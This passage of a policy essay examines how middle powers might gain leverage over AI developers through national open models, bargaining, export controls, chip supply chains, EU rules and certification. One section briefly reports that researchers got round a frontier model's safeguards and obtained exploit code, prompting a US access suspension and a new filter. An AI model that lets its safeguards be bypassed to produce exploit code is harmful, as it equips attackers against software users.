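Switzerland has gone furthest in making a model that outsiders can inspect. In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. They also published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which makes Apertus open source in the strict sense, unlike Large 4.

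Engineers estimate the computing needed to train such a model by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. For the larger Apertus, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is below the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a sixteenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers.

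Apertus's results were respectable for a public project. On a set of general language tests, the Swiss team reported an average of 67.5 per cent for the larger model before the final stages of training, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. But Meta had released Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier, and the best models had improved a great deal since then. Apertus never came close to mattering in the first sense. Its value is that a hospital or a court can find out what went into it, and that other countries can copy the method.

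South Korea chose to fund national models through a competition. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that the government had pledged 530 billion won, about $390 million, to five teams led by Korean companies. Officials would review the teams every six months and drop the weaker ones until two remained. In January 2026, the science ministry removed the team led by Naver, Korea's largest search company, because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The government was paying for independence as well as performance, so it had to decide how much borrowed material a national model could contain.

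The United Arab Emirates has been more willing to build on foreign models. In September 2025, its Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. The university then trained its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, and published the weights, data and training methods. Starting with a foreign model let the team release a product early and work on its own base model in the meantime.

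### Adapting a foreign model and pooling resources

Ukraine's adaptation of Gemma is far cheaper than training from scratch, because Google has already paid for the pre-training. By the same rule of thumb, training a 27-billion-parameter model on a further 100 billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is roughly one four-hundredth of what the larger Apertus model needed, so a university could do it.

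The adapted model can be better than the original in Ukrainian and on Ukrainian law. It will rarely be much better at reasoning, because that ability comes mostly from the base model. Further training can also damage the model's existing skills, so the team has to test for losses as well as gains. When Google publishes a better Gemma, the team will have to repeat much of the work, although it can reuse its data and tests. In the first premise's terms, Ukraine is sustaining an open model rather than building one.

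Pooling resources has so far produced less than its supporters hope. OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, started in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million to build open models for European languages. That is around a tenth of what South Korea pledged, divided among many more partners. Europe's strongest open model came from Mistral, a single company with its own chips. This contrast is weak evidence against the shared lab that Tan and colleagues propose, since nobody has yet funded one on that scale, but it suggests that a coalition would do better to fund one team than to divide its money evenly.

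Countries can also share the cost of running models. Few people can run a 70-billion-parameter model at home, so most need one hosted on servers. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project led by Joshua Tan, co-author of the shared-lab proposal, has offered Apertus to the public since the model's release. It spreads users' requests across computers donated by public institutions and companies. Donated machines are enough for researchers and curious citizens, but a tax authority would want a contract that guarantees service when returns are due.

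### Money

Analysts expected five large American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, or about $80 million an hour. At that rate, they would spend as much as South Korea's entire pledge in about five hours, and as much as OpenEuroLLM's budget in about half an hour. Canada has put 500 million Canadian dollars into its fund for technology companies, not all of which will go to AI models, and the five companies would spend that much in less than five hours.

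The comparison is a little unfair because most of that $700 billion pays for serving customers, including many who are not using AI, and only part of it pays for training models. Mistral's 3,800 chips would cost around $190 million, assuming $50,000 for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. Many middle powers could afford that. Japan's robotics consortium plans to use about seven times as many processors.

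A middle power can therefore pay for one good open model, but the final training run is only part of the cost. Leading companies also pay for failed experiments, very expensive researchers and the next model, which usually needs more computing power than the last. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek have stayed within months of the frontier on much less money than their American rivals, so budget alone does not determine who can keep up. The American and Chinese governments disagree about how the two companies did it.

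### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may help middle powers build open models that matter. In the simplest form, a developer sends the stronger model a great many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than developing the same skills independently, because each answer is a worked example. A model learns much more from a mathematics solution that shows every step than from the bare result.

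Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the technique is not in itself illegal. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing systems. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

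According to Reuters, one unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the gap is only three months partly because Chinese companies can easily query American models, and it could widen if American companies get better at stopping them. Middle powers that rely on adapting Chinese models would then fall further behind too.

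A middle power could try the same shortcut, but that would be awkward for a government that hopes to be trusted and to negotiate rules with the same American companies. The resulting model would also still depend on a foreign one for its abilities. Distilling from open models whose licences allow it avoids the legal problem, but it means copying a system that is already months behind.

### Whether national models are worth building if they soon go out of date

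The Tony Blair Institute objects to national models mainly because they fall behind within months. By Raschka's method, if a country published a model six months behind the frontier and replaced it every two years, its model would be 18 months behind on average and 30 months behind just before each replacement. By then, a free download from abroad would probably be better at almost everything, including the national language.

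Supporters reply that the country also gets people who know how to train a model. Mistral's experience partly supports this. In the three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, Mistral raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 per cent with further training. A country that had only downloaded the preview would have needed equally good engineers to do that. The institute accepts the need for such people but thinks a country can train them more cheaply by having them adapt foreign models. It is right about most of the skills, though probably not about pre-training, which people learn mainly by doing it. Some of the engineers, once trained, will leave for better-paid jobs in San Francisco.

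The other reply is that a national model, even an out-of-date one, is a kind of insurance against losing the supply of foreign models. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing strong models, only countries with their own teams could make new ones. The value of this insurance depends on how likely the releases are to stop. A country loses it if the government pays for one model and then lets the team disperse, so the government has to keep paying for engineers and chips even in years when the free foreign models are better.

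## Whether an open model gives a state leverage

People who say that an open model gives a state leverage may mean that the state depends less on foreign suppliers, gets better terms from them, or can change how they behave. Suppose a tax office can switch to an open model on its own servers if an American company's service stops. The office then depends less on that company. If it mentions this option in its next contract negotiation and gets a lower price, it has better terms. If the company also agrees to let outside experts test every new model before release, the office has changed how the company behaves towards everyone.

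The proposal requires influence over how companies behave, which is by far the hardest of these to get. Reducing dependence on a supplier often has to come first, as Carney argued at Davos, but it is not leverage in the strict sense because the supplier doesn't have to do anything differently.

### The objection that a published model carries no threat

A seller usually gets leverage from being able to refuse a sale. A state that has published a model's weights has given that up.

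The publisher of an open model can still withhold a few things. It can delay the next version or refuse to help users run the current one. Mistral also controls who may offer Large 4 as a paid service. But losing these things would hardly affect a frontier developer, and a freer licence leaves the publisher with less to withhold.

A state that wanted to make threats would do better with a closed model. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a possible market, "Specialized Frontiers", where models are fairly cheap to build and different companies lead in different niches. A middle power with the world's best model for designing turbines could then charge for it, or refuse it to a country that would not negotiate.

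Supporters of open models can reply that buyers have bargaining power too. A tenant who has another flat to move into can often get a lower rent without owning anything the landlord wants, because the landlord would rather take less than lose the tenant. In negotiation theory, the other flat is the tenant's outside option, which is what the tenant has left if the talks fail. An open model could be the outside option for a government that buys access to a closed one.

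### A bargaining example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a state, and that its fallback without a deal is worth 40. Suppose also that serving the state costs the supplier nothing extra. A deal then creates a gain of 60, the difference between the two. If the two sides split the gain equally, the supplier charges 30:

price = (100 − value of the fallback) ÷ 2

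Now suppose a better open model raises the value of the fallback to 80. A deal then creates a gain of only 20, so the supplier can charge only 10.

| Fallback | Gain from a deal | Supplier's price | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

The better fallback saves the state 20 a year even if nobody there ever uses it, as long as the supplier believes the state could switch. But if switching would cost 30 in retraining staff and rewriting software, the open model is worth only 50 as a fallback, and the supplier can charge 25. A government that wants the full discount therefore has to test the open model in advance and keep people who know how to run it.

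A better fallback is worth more if there is no deal, for instance because the supplier's government forbids one. The state then has only its fallback, so raising the fallback's value from 40 to 80 gains the state 40 a year, twice as much as in a successful negotiation.

The equal split probably overstates the leverage of small states, many of which don't negotiate prices at all. OpenAI publishes its prices, and a small ministry is likely to pay them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the strongest version of GPT-5.6, released this summer, at $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $30 per million tokens it produced. Good open models may push such prices down, but they do so for every customer.

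### When a foreign open model does the same job

In the example, the price doesn't depend on who built the fallback. If a free Chinese model is worth 80, the state pays only 10. If the state then builds its own model, worth 60, the Chinese one is still its best fallback, so the price stays at 10 and the domestic model adds no leverage.

The domestic model starts to matter if the Chinese one becomes unavailable. It then raises the value of the state's fallback from 40 to 60, which lowers the supplier's price from 30 to 20. If the chance of losing the Chinese model in a given year is one in five, the domestic model saves the state an average of 2 a year on its contract. That saving alone would justify the project only if the model cost very little to build. Brookings similarly argues that near-frontier Chinese models cost so little to obtain that they weaken the commercial case for building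 another general-purpose one.

A domestic model can also be useful where people do not trust the foreign one. Brookings expects that some regulators, security services and insurers will not accept, at any price, a Chinese system controlling critical processes in places such as hospitals, electricity grids, water systems, railways and ports. For a grid operator that may not use a Chinese model, a domestic model worth 60 may well be the best fallback. This is a good argument for a few specialised systems but a weak one for a national chatbot. Brookings recommends that middle powers adapt a Chinese or American open-weight model wherever they can do so securely and cheaply.

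### Why better terms are not rules

A state could use its bargaining power to ask for something other than a discount. In the example, it could keep paying 30 and ask for a condition that costs the supplier 20, such as storing the state's data locally. A government that cares more about data than money might prefer this.

A rule about how the company builds frontier models would cost far more, because it would affect the company's whole business. Suppose delaying each new model for outside testing would cost the developer 1,000 a year. Fifty states like the one in the example would have to give up their entire discounts to pay for it. Countries that kept their discounts would benefit from the testing just as much, so each government would be tempted to leave the bargaining to the others.

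A better fallback also makes the state a less valuable customer. The supplier loses 30 a year if a state with a poor fallback leaves, but only 10 if the state has a good one. An open model makes the state more willing to leave, but it also makes the company less worried about losing the state's business. An open model therefore helps a state get a fair price much more than it helps the state change how a company trains its models.

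### The June 2026 cut-off

In early June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the US government ended all foreign access less than two weeks later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same new model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

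On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and other foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company turned both models off for everyone, including users in the United States and India, but kept its other models available. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

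The dispute began when researchers at Amazon reported that they had got round Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

The restrictions eased in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Bloomberg count of 20 partners.

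OpenAI said that it had limited the release at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default, but Winter-Levy writes that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company. The restriction was not based on nationality, and most Americans had to wait too.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Mythos took longer to reach some users. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

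Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* that by 8 July OpenAI had permission for a full release of GPT-5.6. The model became public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first American frontier model to go through a government access process before release.

### What an open model would have changed

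An open model would have changed little for most foreign customers in June, because they could still use Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. It would have mattered much more if the order had covered every Anthropic model, or every American one. Nobody outside the US government can know how likely such an order is. But the June order took effect immediately, so a country that starts preparing a fallback only after a wider order is issued will be too late.

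A fallback also has to be ready to use. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call the suspended models, including automated systems that nobody operates directly. It also advised them to check their promises to customers, their rules on handling data and their testing procedures before moving the work to another model. A hospital that did all this for the first time after losing access could easily take longer than the three weeks the suspension lasted.

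It is less clear how much an open model would have helped the organisations that used Mythos to defend computer networks. Open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by several months, so they would probably have missed some flaws that Mythos could find. But Kimi K2.7 found the flaws described in the Amazon report and reproduced the code that exploited one of them. An agency checking routine software might therefore have lost little by switching to an open model, while one facing a very skilled attacker might have lost a lot.

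A middle power's open model would probably not have changed Washington's decision. Officials were worried about what people might do with Fable, and a weaker model from another country would not have eased that worry. An equally capable open model would have weakened the case for controls, because restricting Fable achieves little if anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Anthropic made a version of this argument on 12 June, the day of the order, but the controls stayed in place for another 18 days. During that time, the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

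By the end of June, Anthropic, a frontier developer, had made promises to the US government about how it would test and release its models. It committed to giving officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Middle powers would like similar promises, but they lack the legal power the American government had to stop the company from serving its customers.

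Some analysts would rather have middle powers make themselves valuable to American companies. The research group Forethought suggests that these countries host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in the companies and use frontier AI widely, so that cutting them off becomes expensive. The June order shows a weakness in relying on wide use, because Anthropic did not want to cut anyone off and its losses did not prevent the order. Forethought argues more convincingly that data centres abroad would strengthen the companies' position with Washington.

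In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that tying European industry to American labs would only deepen their hold on Europe, the opposite of what supporters of this kind of integration promise. Chatham House is more sympathetic, because siding with a superpower gives a country advanced technology quickly and saves it the cost of development. But it warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. Having an open model on its own servers limits how much a country can lose in that situation, even if it buys most of its AI from American companies.

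### Whether China will keep supplying open models

In the bargaining example, a country had little reason to build its own model while a better Chinese one was free. Whether such a model stays free depends on the Chinese government as well as Chinese companies. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

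The draft therefore doesn't threaten a country's existing copies of Qwen or DeepSeek. It is a bigger concern for anyone counting on the next version, because the government can refuse even a simple licence. The draft already affects exports, since companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

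The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign ministry could therefore keep renting a restricted model that runs in China, but might need Beijing's approval to run it on its own servers. Renting gives other countries the least independence, because it leaves them exposed to the sort of cut-off that Anthropic's customers experienced in June.

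Some companies release free weights to help sell their cloud services. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this strategy to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms. If a country rents servers and support from the Chinese company that released the model, its free copy of the weights is a weaker fallback than it seems.

The supply of open models has continued so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, 19 days after the draft appeared. One release is weak evidence about what Beijing will allow in two years, especially if Chinese models become much better at hacking or take the lead. The supply looks secure enough for a country to build ordinary services on these models if it saves a copy of each, but not secure enough for a government to assume that its fallback will keep improving.

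### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a fallback is worth also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. In the bargaining example, the premium is 60 with the poor fallback and 20 with the good one. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios:

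| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Small frontier premium** | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| **Large frontier premium** | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power bring large improvements, the leading labs prevent distillation, and American export controls help keep China behind in chips. The US government then has the means and a strong reason to restrict the best models. Its allies may negotiate some access, particularly for government agencies, but the public gets much less.

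An open model is most valuable in Adopt for Advantage. Because the premium is small, it can do nearly everything a closed model can, and because progress is slow, it remains useful for years. A country could adapt one model thoroughly and train its civil servants to use it without having to start again a year later. But states also need bargaining power least in this scenario, because suppliers would have to compete with free alternatives and the US government would gain little by withholding abilities that anyone could download.

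*Transform or Die* also argues that open models are close to the frontier, but that each one soon goes out of date, so a steady supply of new models matters more than any one model. Unless foreign releases stopped, a middle power would benefit more from becoming good at switching models than from building its own.

Slow progress and a large premium, as in Tiered Access, would give middle powers more time to catch up. Until they did, an open model would mainly help the countries the United States gave the least access. It would be a poor substitute for the best systems, but it would not fall much further behind them each year.

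In Chokepoint World, an open model is worth least as a substitute, although a country may need one badly. If access to the frontier becomes worth 300 in the bargaining example while the open model is still worth 80, the supplier can now charge 110. For security agencies, a model can even lose value while its abilities stay the same, because a defensive model that was good enough against last year's attackers may fail against this year's. Leicht warns that countries may need near-frontier systems to protect themselves from AI-powered attacks, just when the states that have such systems are guarding them closely.

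The frontier premium can grow even when the lag in months, which researchers usually measure, stays the same. If open models stay four months behind while progress doubles in speed, the difference in ability roughly doubles. The premium also depends on the task. In late 2026, a government could reasonably think it was in Transform or Die for office work and close to Chokepoint World for cybersecurity.

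How freely the great powers share AI may also depend on what it is most useful for. AI Frontiers argues that they can keep AI to themselves if its main value is military. If its value is mainly economic, they benefit from a lead only by spreading the technology through their own economies and ideally to allies. A middle power might then have good access even with a large premium, because American companies would want its business and Washington would have less reason to object.

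An open model is therefore most useful as a fallback in the scenarios that threaten a state least. Winter-Levy considers leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI most threatens the economic and political position of middle powers. A state can still refuse to sell a scarce component, but it cannot withhold a model that has already been published.

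## Leverage from supply chains, markets and testing

Middle powers can also try to influence AI companies in other ways. A few make machines or parts that advanced chip factories need, the EU can set conditions for selling in its large market, governments buy a lot of technology, and some states are good at testing AI systems. Cutting off chip supplies could do the most to slow frontier development, but it is also the most dangerous threat for a middle power to make. EU law already places duties on frontier developers, although companies can confine some of the effects to Europe.

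### Who controls the chokepoints

The main chokepoints in AI are in chipmaking. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI stack using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of how far a few suppliers dominate a market. It squares each supplier's share, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by 10,000:

index = 10,000 × (s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

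A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
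| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge processors. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. Japan's strength is in materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Shin-Etsu and SUMCO among the major suppliers of silicon wafers, and several Japanese companies as important makers of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits.

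A state that controls a chokepoint can threaten to cut off supplies, which is usually a stronger threat than threatening to raise the price. If a chemical makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only about 1 per cent more expensive, but without the chemical nobody can make the chip. Akimitsu's most extreme example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's supply in its basic form, and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

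The Netherlands could put pressure on American AI companies only indirectly, because ASML sells to chipmakers. To slow OpenAI, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying companies such as TSMC, ASML's largest customer. Existing data centres would keep running, so the effect would build slowly as new factories failed to open. Stopping repairs would work faster, since ASML's engineers service its machines in customers' factories. A long embargo could greatly slow frontier development, because developers need more and more chips to train and run larger models.

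Most middle powers have nothing like this to withhold, and would struggle to create something similar. An EUV machine's light source has more than 450,000 components, and its laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice. Developing the technology cost tens of billions of dollars. ASML began in 1984 with heavy government support, which other governments could copy. But it also had luck they could not copy, as trade tensions that kept out its Japanese rivals later helped it gain a licence to American research.

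### Why states rarely threaten to use them

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, uses interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials to test whether ASML gave the Dutch government leverage over Washington. The interviews cover talks between 2022 and 2024, when the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than EUV.

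The Dutch and American governments reached a deal in January 2023 and agreed the timetable in advance. The Netherlands did not impose controls until June, and ASML could keep shipping some of the machines until January 2024. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, so the Dutch seemed at first to have done well. But they revoked licences for the extra shipments soon after American officials found out about them.

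The United States could also have acted alone. Its foreign direct product rule lets it control goods made abroad with American technology, and ASML's machines contain a good deal of it. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why the Biden administration had not used it sooner, the main answer was the administration's commitment to alliances. No former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

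This is useful evidence, although former officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. The talks also tested only whether the Netherlands could resist an American demand, and getting Washington to accept limits on its own AI companies would be harder.

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace it, losing access would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand retaliation. ASML easily meets the first condition, but the Netherlands probably fails the other two. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue came from Europe in 2025, and that an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for its EUV machines. The Dutch government could not cut off ASML's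 foreign customers without wrecking the company, and Washington could stop the light sources from leaving California.

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, adds that the Netherlands depends on the United States for its security and on a financial system that Washington largely controls. The paper recommends keeping such leverage as a deterrent within alliances. A deterrent may help a country keep its access to AI, but it gives other countries no say in how companies build AI.

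A country that uses a chokepoint can also lose it, because the target may develop its own suppliers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea did this after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. The paper proposes that middle powers form small coalitions that combine their specialities, so that members depend on one another and are harder to pressure. This could make a threat more credible, but members such as Japan and South Korea would have to agree on when to make it.

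Dutch ministers have become more combative this year. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling or servicing many of its machines in China, which accounts for about a fifth of its revenue. If the Netherlands and Japan did not match American controls within 150 days, the US would extend its own rule to any machine with even one American component. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Congress may attach the bill to its annual defence legislation, and warns that China could retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing machines there.

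In June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in Washington, the same week that the Netherlands was lobbying there against the US bill to curb ASML's sales, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to". If the bill becomes law, the government plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

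Any such countermeasures would aim to protect ASML's sales. The Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, goes further and proposes withholding ASML's machines from the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American AI. That would use the chokepoint as leverage over AI, but Boekestijn asks only for access to the models, not for new rules for their developers. When Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, the EU held talks with the White House to restore it, according to The Next Web (2026).

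A supply-chain chokepoint may be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for pressuring countries into one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls the concentrated chip supply chain "a governance asset". Because there are few factories, inspectors have fewer places to watch and can count new chips as they leave. The paper recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could help enforce the limits, though they would lose some sales. They would then have a good claim to help write the rules, but the two great powers would have to want an agreement first.

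### The dispute over the Brussels effect

A government with a large market can make companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there. Companies sometimes follow the same rules everywhere because running two systems costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect because EU standards often spread abroad this way. The usual example is the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Firms rebuilt how they stored and processed European customers' data, and many had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else.

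Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this will happen with AI. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures, and other customers only what their own laws require. Writing two sets of documents is cheap compared with training the model. Christoph accepts that the most advanced models may be an exception if the EU requires changes to the models themselves.

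Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already apply to the model. Making a different model for each market would be too expensive, so companies that sign the code will in effect follow it worldwide. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models.

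Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year in Europe (the numbers are again invented). For each new rule, it can comply everywhere, comply only in Europe, or leave the European market and lose that profit.

| Rule | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of complying only in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed paperwork | 20 | 5 |
| Filtering the training data | 30 | 80 |
| Waiting three months before each release | 300 | 25 |

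The developer would write the extra paperwork only for Europe, and only Europeans would get new models three months late. The developer would filter the data for all its customers, because a separate European version would mean training a second model.

So each side is right about some of the code's duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering training data, staging access to a model and protecting unreleased models from theft as examples of the code's safety measures. A company can stage access country by country, but filtering changes the model itself, and protection against theft is also hard to confine to Europe because a thief needs only one copy. The code therefore has a good chance of changing how companies prepare and guard their models, but much less chance of slowing their releases outside Europe.

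The EU can also punish developers that break the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A recall order could apply to a closed model on a company's servers, but it would bind the company only in Europe.

Few middle powers could copy the EU. If a developer made a profit of only 20 in a country and filtering the data cost 30, it would leave. Leicht warns that complying with local rules may make it unprofitable to offer a full range of AI services in a country without a strong sector that uses them. Even the EU might have to accept later access or American trade retaliation. Schwab and colleagues also report Leicht's view that this sort of regulation once worked because few politicians paid attention to it, and that politicians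 now do. If the US government treats a European fine as an attack on a national asset, the outcome no longer depends only on the cost to the developer.

### Governments as customers

Governments can also set conditions when they buy technology. They do not need a new law for this, and a supplier that refuses loses only the contract. For example, a health service could require every bidder to let outside experts test its model, though the service might have to pay more or accept a weaker product.

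Buying power gives a country leverage only if the seller needs its business and the country can buy elsewhere. Sim and colleagues estimate that the UK accounts for about 3 per cent of world demand for cloud computing. Amazon and Microsoft together take 70 to 80 per cent of UK cloud revenue, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider each year. A British threat to leave would therefore put little pressure on either company. Even joint buying with the EU would help only a little, because there are few large alternatives.

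Germany had more success in quantum computing, which is a much younger market. Its defence ministry ordered a €67 million system from Universal Quantum, a British company, and secured control of the intellectual property in the finished product. An order of that size is very important to a small company but would be negligible to Amazon or Microsoft.

Brookings suggests that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another in areas such as health care, transport and critical infrastructure, where reliability and control matter more than cost. These commitments could keep middle powers' suppliers in business and give their governments a say over how AI works in hospitals and on railways. They would probably have little effect on how Anthropic or Moonshot trains its next general-purpose model, unless many governments attached the same condition to their contracts with those companies.

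### Vouching for systems that great powers cannot check

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some middle powers may gain influence by testing and certifying AI, because it is difficult to explain what large models do. Even someone with all of a model's weights may not know why it gave a particular answer, and different explanation methods can give contradictory results. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests, audits and records. They did something similar with medicines, using clinical trials to approve drugs that nobody fully understood and then watching for side effects.

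The United States and China have little reason to trust each other's tests of AI systems. Tran argues that a capable state with ties to both could certify systems, translate between the two countries' rules and so influence what counts as safe. The paper calls such states "technological swing states" and describes three ways they gain influence, with a country as an example of each.

South Korea uses "delay and hedging", putting off a firm commitment to either the United States or China. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, Seoul won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American tools. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

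Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks without aligning with any of them on everything. It published an AI governance framework in 2019 and has kept updating it, and industry groups have used it as a template. Tran argues that Singapore's certificates and audits also carry weight in neighbouring countries because many of Southeast Asia's data cables and cloud services run through the city-state.

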